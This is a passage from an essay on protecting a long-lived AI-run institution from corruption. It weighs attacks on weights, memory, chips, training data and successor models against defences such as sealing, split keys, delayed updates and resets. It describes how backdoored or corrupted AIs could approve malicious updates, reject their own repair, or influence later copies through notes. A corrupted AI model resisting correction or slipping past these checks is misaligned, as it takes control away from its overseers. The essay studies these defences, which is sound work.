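| Stored weights | Permission to write to storage, or control of the software that loads models | Yes for outsiders, but authorised updates need the same access |
| Memory, through Rowhammer | A program running on the same machine | Yes, by running nobody else's programs there |
| Malicious circuits | A role in designing or making the chips | Only after it controls the whole supply chain |
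| Learning data | A way to influence what the AI reads or records | Only by ending the AI's learning |
| Successors | Influence over how the next AI is made | Yes for outsiders, but not for the AIs that do the work |

Rowhammer is probably the easiest route to close. The GPU attacks worked because cloud companies let strangers share their hardware, and an institution with its own data centres would have no reason to do that. Editing a checkpoint from outside would also become very hard.

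Chips are harder to secure, even for an AI that designs its own. It would have to build its first factory with machines and design software that others made, and its chips could inherit a flaw from them, as Thompson's compilers inherited one from earlier compilers. A large lead in intelligence would help the AI look for such a flaw before it scrapped the old equipment.

However, these routes close mainly because the institution controls buildings, networks and factories. Intelligence could help it gain that control but is no substitute for it. If a superintelligent AI ran on a company's servers, anyone at the company who could edit its weights could still bypass its judgment.

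However much territory the institution controls, attackers can still tamper with the data the AI learns from, because it has to learn from the people it supervises. The AI's judgment does help here, since it can compare sources and notice when records look too tidy. But no experiment has shown how intelligent a judge would have to be to catch poisoned data like that in *Phantom Transfer*.

### One chance in 50,000

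How good would all this have to be? Suppose an institution wants a 99% chance of getting through 500 years without permanent corruption. Risk compounds over the years just as it does over successions, so a constant yearly risk *p* has to satisfy:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.99

This gives a *p* of about 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000 per year, for all routes combined. If attackers made 1,000 serious attempts a year, each could have at most a 1 in 50 million chance of success.

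Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending its civilisation this century. The target yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 adds up to 0.2% a century, which is 20 times as high. But natural disasters aren't directed at weak points, as attacks can be. People can also use craters to estimate how often asteroids hit, while there is no similar record for attacks on superintelligent AIs.

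Neither the institution's survival nor a run of sound successions would confirm the figure. Even if the yearly risk were 0.1%, which is 50 times too high, the institution would have a 61% chance of lasting 500 years.

A lead in intelligence might reduce the risk from outsiders to this level, and the risk could fall further as the AI fixed more flaws. But that would require the institution to keep improving its defenses, with an update for each improvement.

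### The dilemma of updates

An institution could seal its AI by making the weights and software impossible to change. This would block bad updates, but it would also prevent anyone from fixing the founders' errors or any flaw that attackers later discovered. The Caliptra bug was in the update process, so a chip that accepted no updates would not have had it, but any other bug in that chip would have been permanent.

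A sealed AI would also keep its old cryptography while attackers improved their methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed signature method meant to resist quantum computers. Nobody was using HAWK to protect a real system, so people could choose another method instead, but a sealed AI that relied on HAWK would be unable to replace it.

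Sealing an AI off does not keep everything out either. Banerjee and Aarne mention Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The control systems it attacked had no internet connection, and it probably reached them on USB drives. A sealed AI would still need electricity, spare parts and information about the world.

The alternative is to keep a channel for updates and guard it. In 2020 attackers compromised such a channel at SolarWinds, an American software company, by adding malicious code to an update before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. Omohundro wrote in 2008 that AIs would have to be especially careful when modifying themselves, and noted that attackers had already disguised malicious programs as updates.

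Making an AI more intelligent doesn't settle who should control its update channel. If the officers' signatures are enough to install an update, anyone who captures their keys can change the AI, however intelligent it is. If the AI must also agree, greater intelligence makes it better at rejecting malicious updates, but also better at rejecting its own repair if it has been corrupted.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist all changes except those made in a few ways it endorses, such as by democratic vote. Citizens could then correct its values, but attackers would also know which process to capture. An AI that obeyed the rules would carry out the result of a rigged vote unless it detected the rigging.

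### Split keys, delays and resets

One partial answer is to divide control of updates among several parties. Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a secret in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7. The owner draws a line that has a height of 7 at zero, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each of three people one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line and read off the 7. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can have any height at zero. (Real systems do this with remainders, and can let the holders sign an update without ever putting the key together.)

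The owner has to choose how many holders must agree. Suppose there are five, and each share has an independent 10% chance of being stolen in some period and a 10% chance of being lost:

| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that too few survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring more shares protects against theft but makes it more likely that the institution locks itself out. More holders would reduce both risks, as long as they were independent. If they were all copies of one AI, a single backdoor could give an attacker every share.

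The institution could also publish each update and wait a year before installing it. If reviewers had an independent 20% chance each month of noticing a malicious update, they would miss it only 7% of the time. But every known flaw would stay open for that year. Publishing a repair also shows attackers the flaw it fixes, and the Firefox experiment suggests that AI can quickly turn that knowledge into a working attack. Keeping repairs secret would avoid this, but then fewer people could review them. And if the institution allowed emergency updates without a delay, attackers would have a reason to stage an emergency.

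The institution could also regularly reset its AIs to a trusted checkpoint. If a memory fault corrupted an AI once a century on average, daily resets would remove the corruption after about half a day. But the AI would forget what it had learned that day, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that constantly resetting every AI would make it impossible to act competently. They would let some AIs run for longer, supervised by others that are reset more often. The AIs could leave notes for their later selves, though a corrupted AI could use its notes to influence them.

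Resets and delays work better together. Half a day is long enough for a corrupted AI to approve a malicious update. If every update needed approval on seven consecutive days, from an AI reset each morning, a memory fault lasting one day would not be enough to get a malicious update approved. But the institution would have to wait a week for each repair, and all seven approvals would still come from the same checkpoint, so a backdoor in that checkpoint could make the AI approve the update every time.
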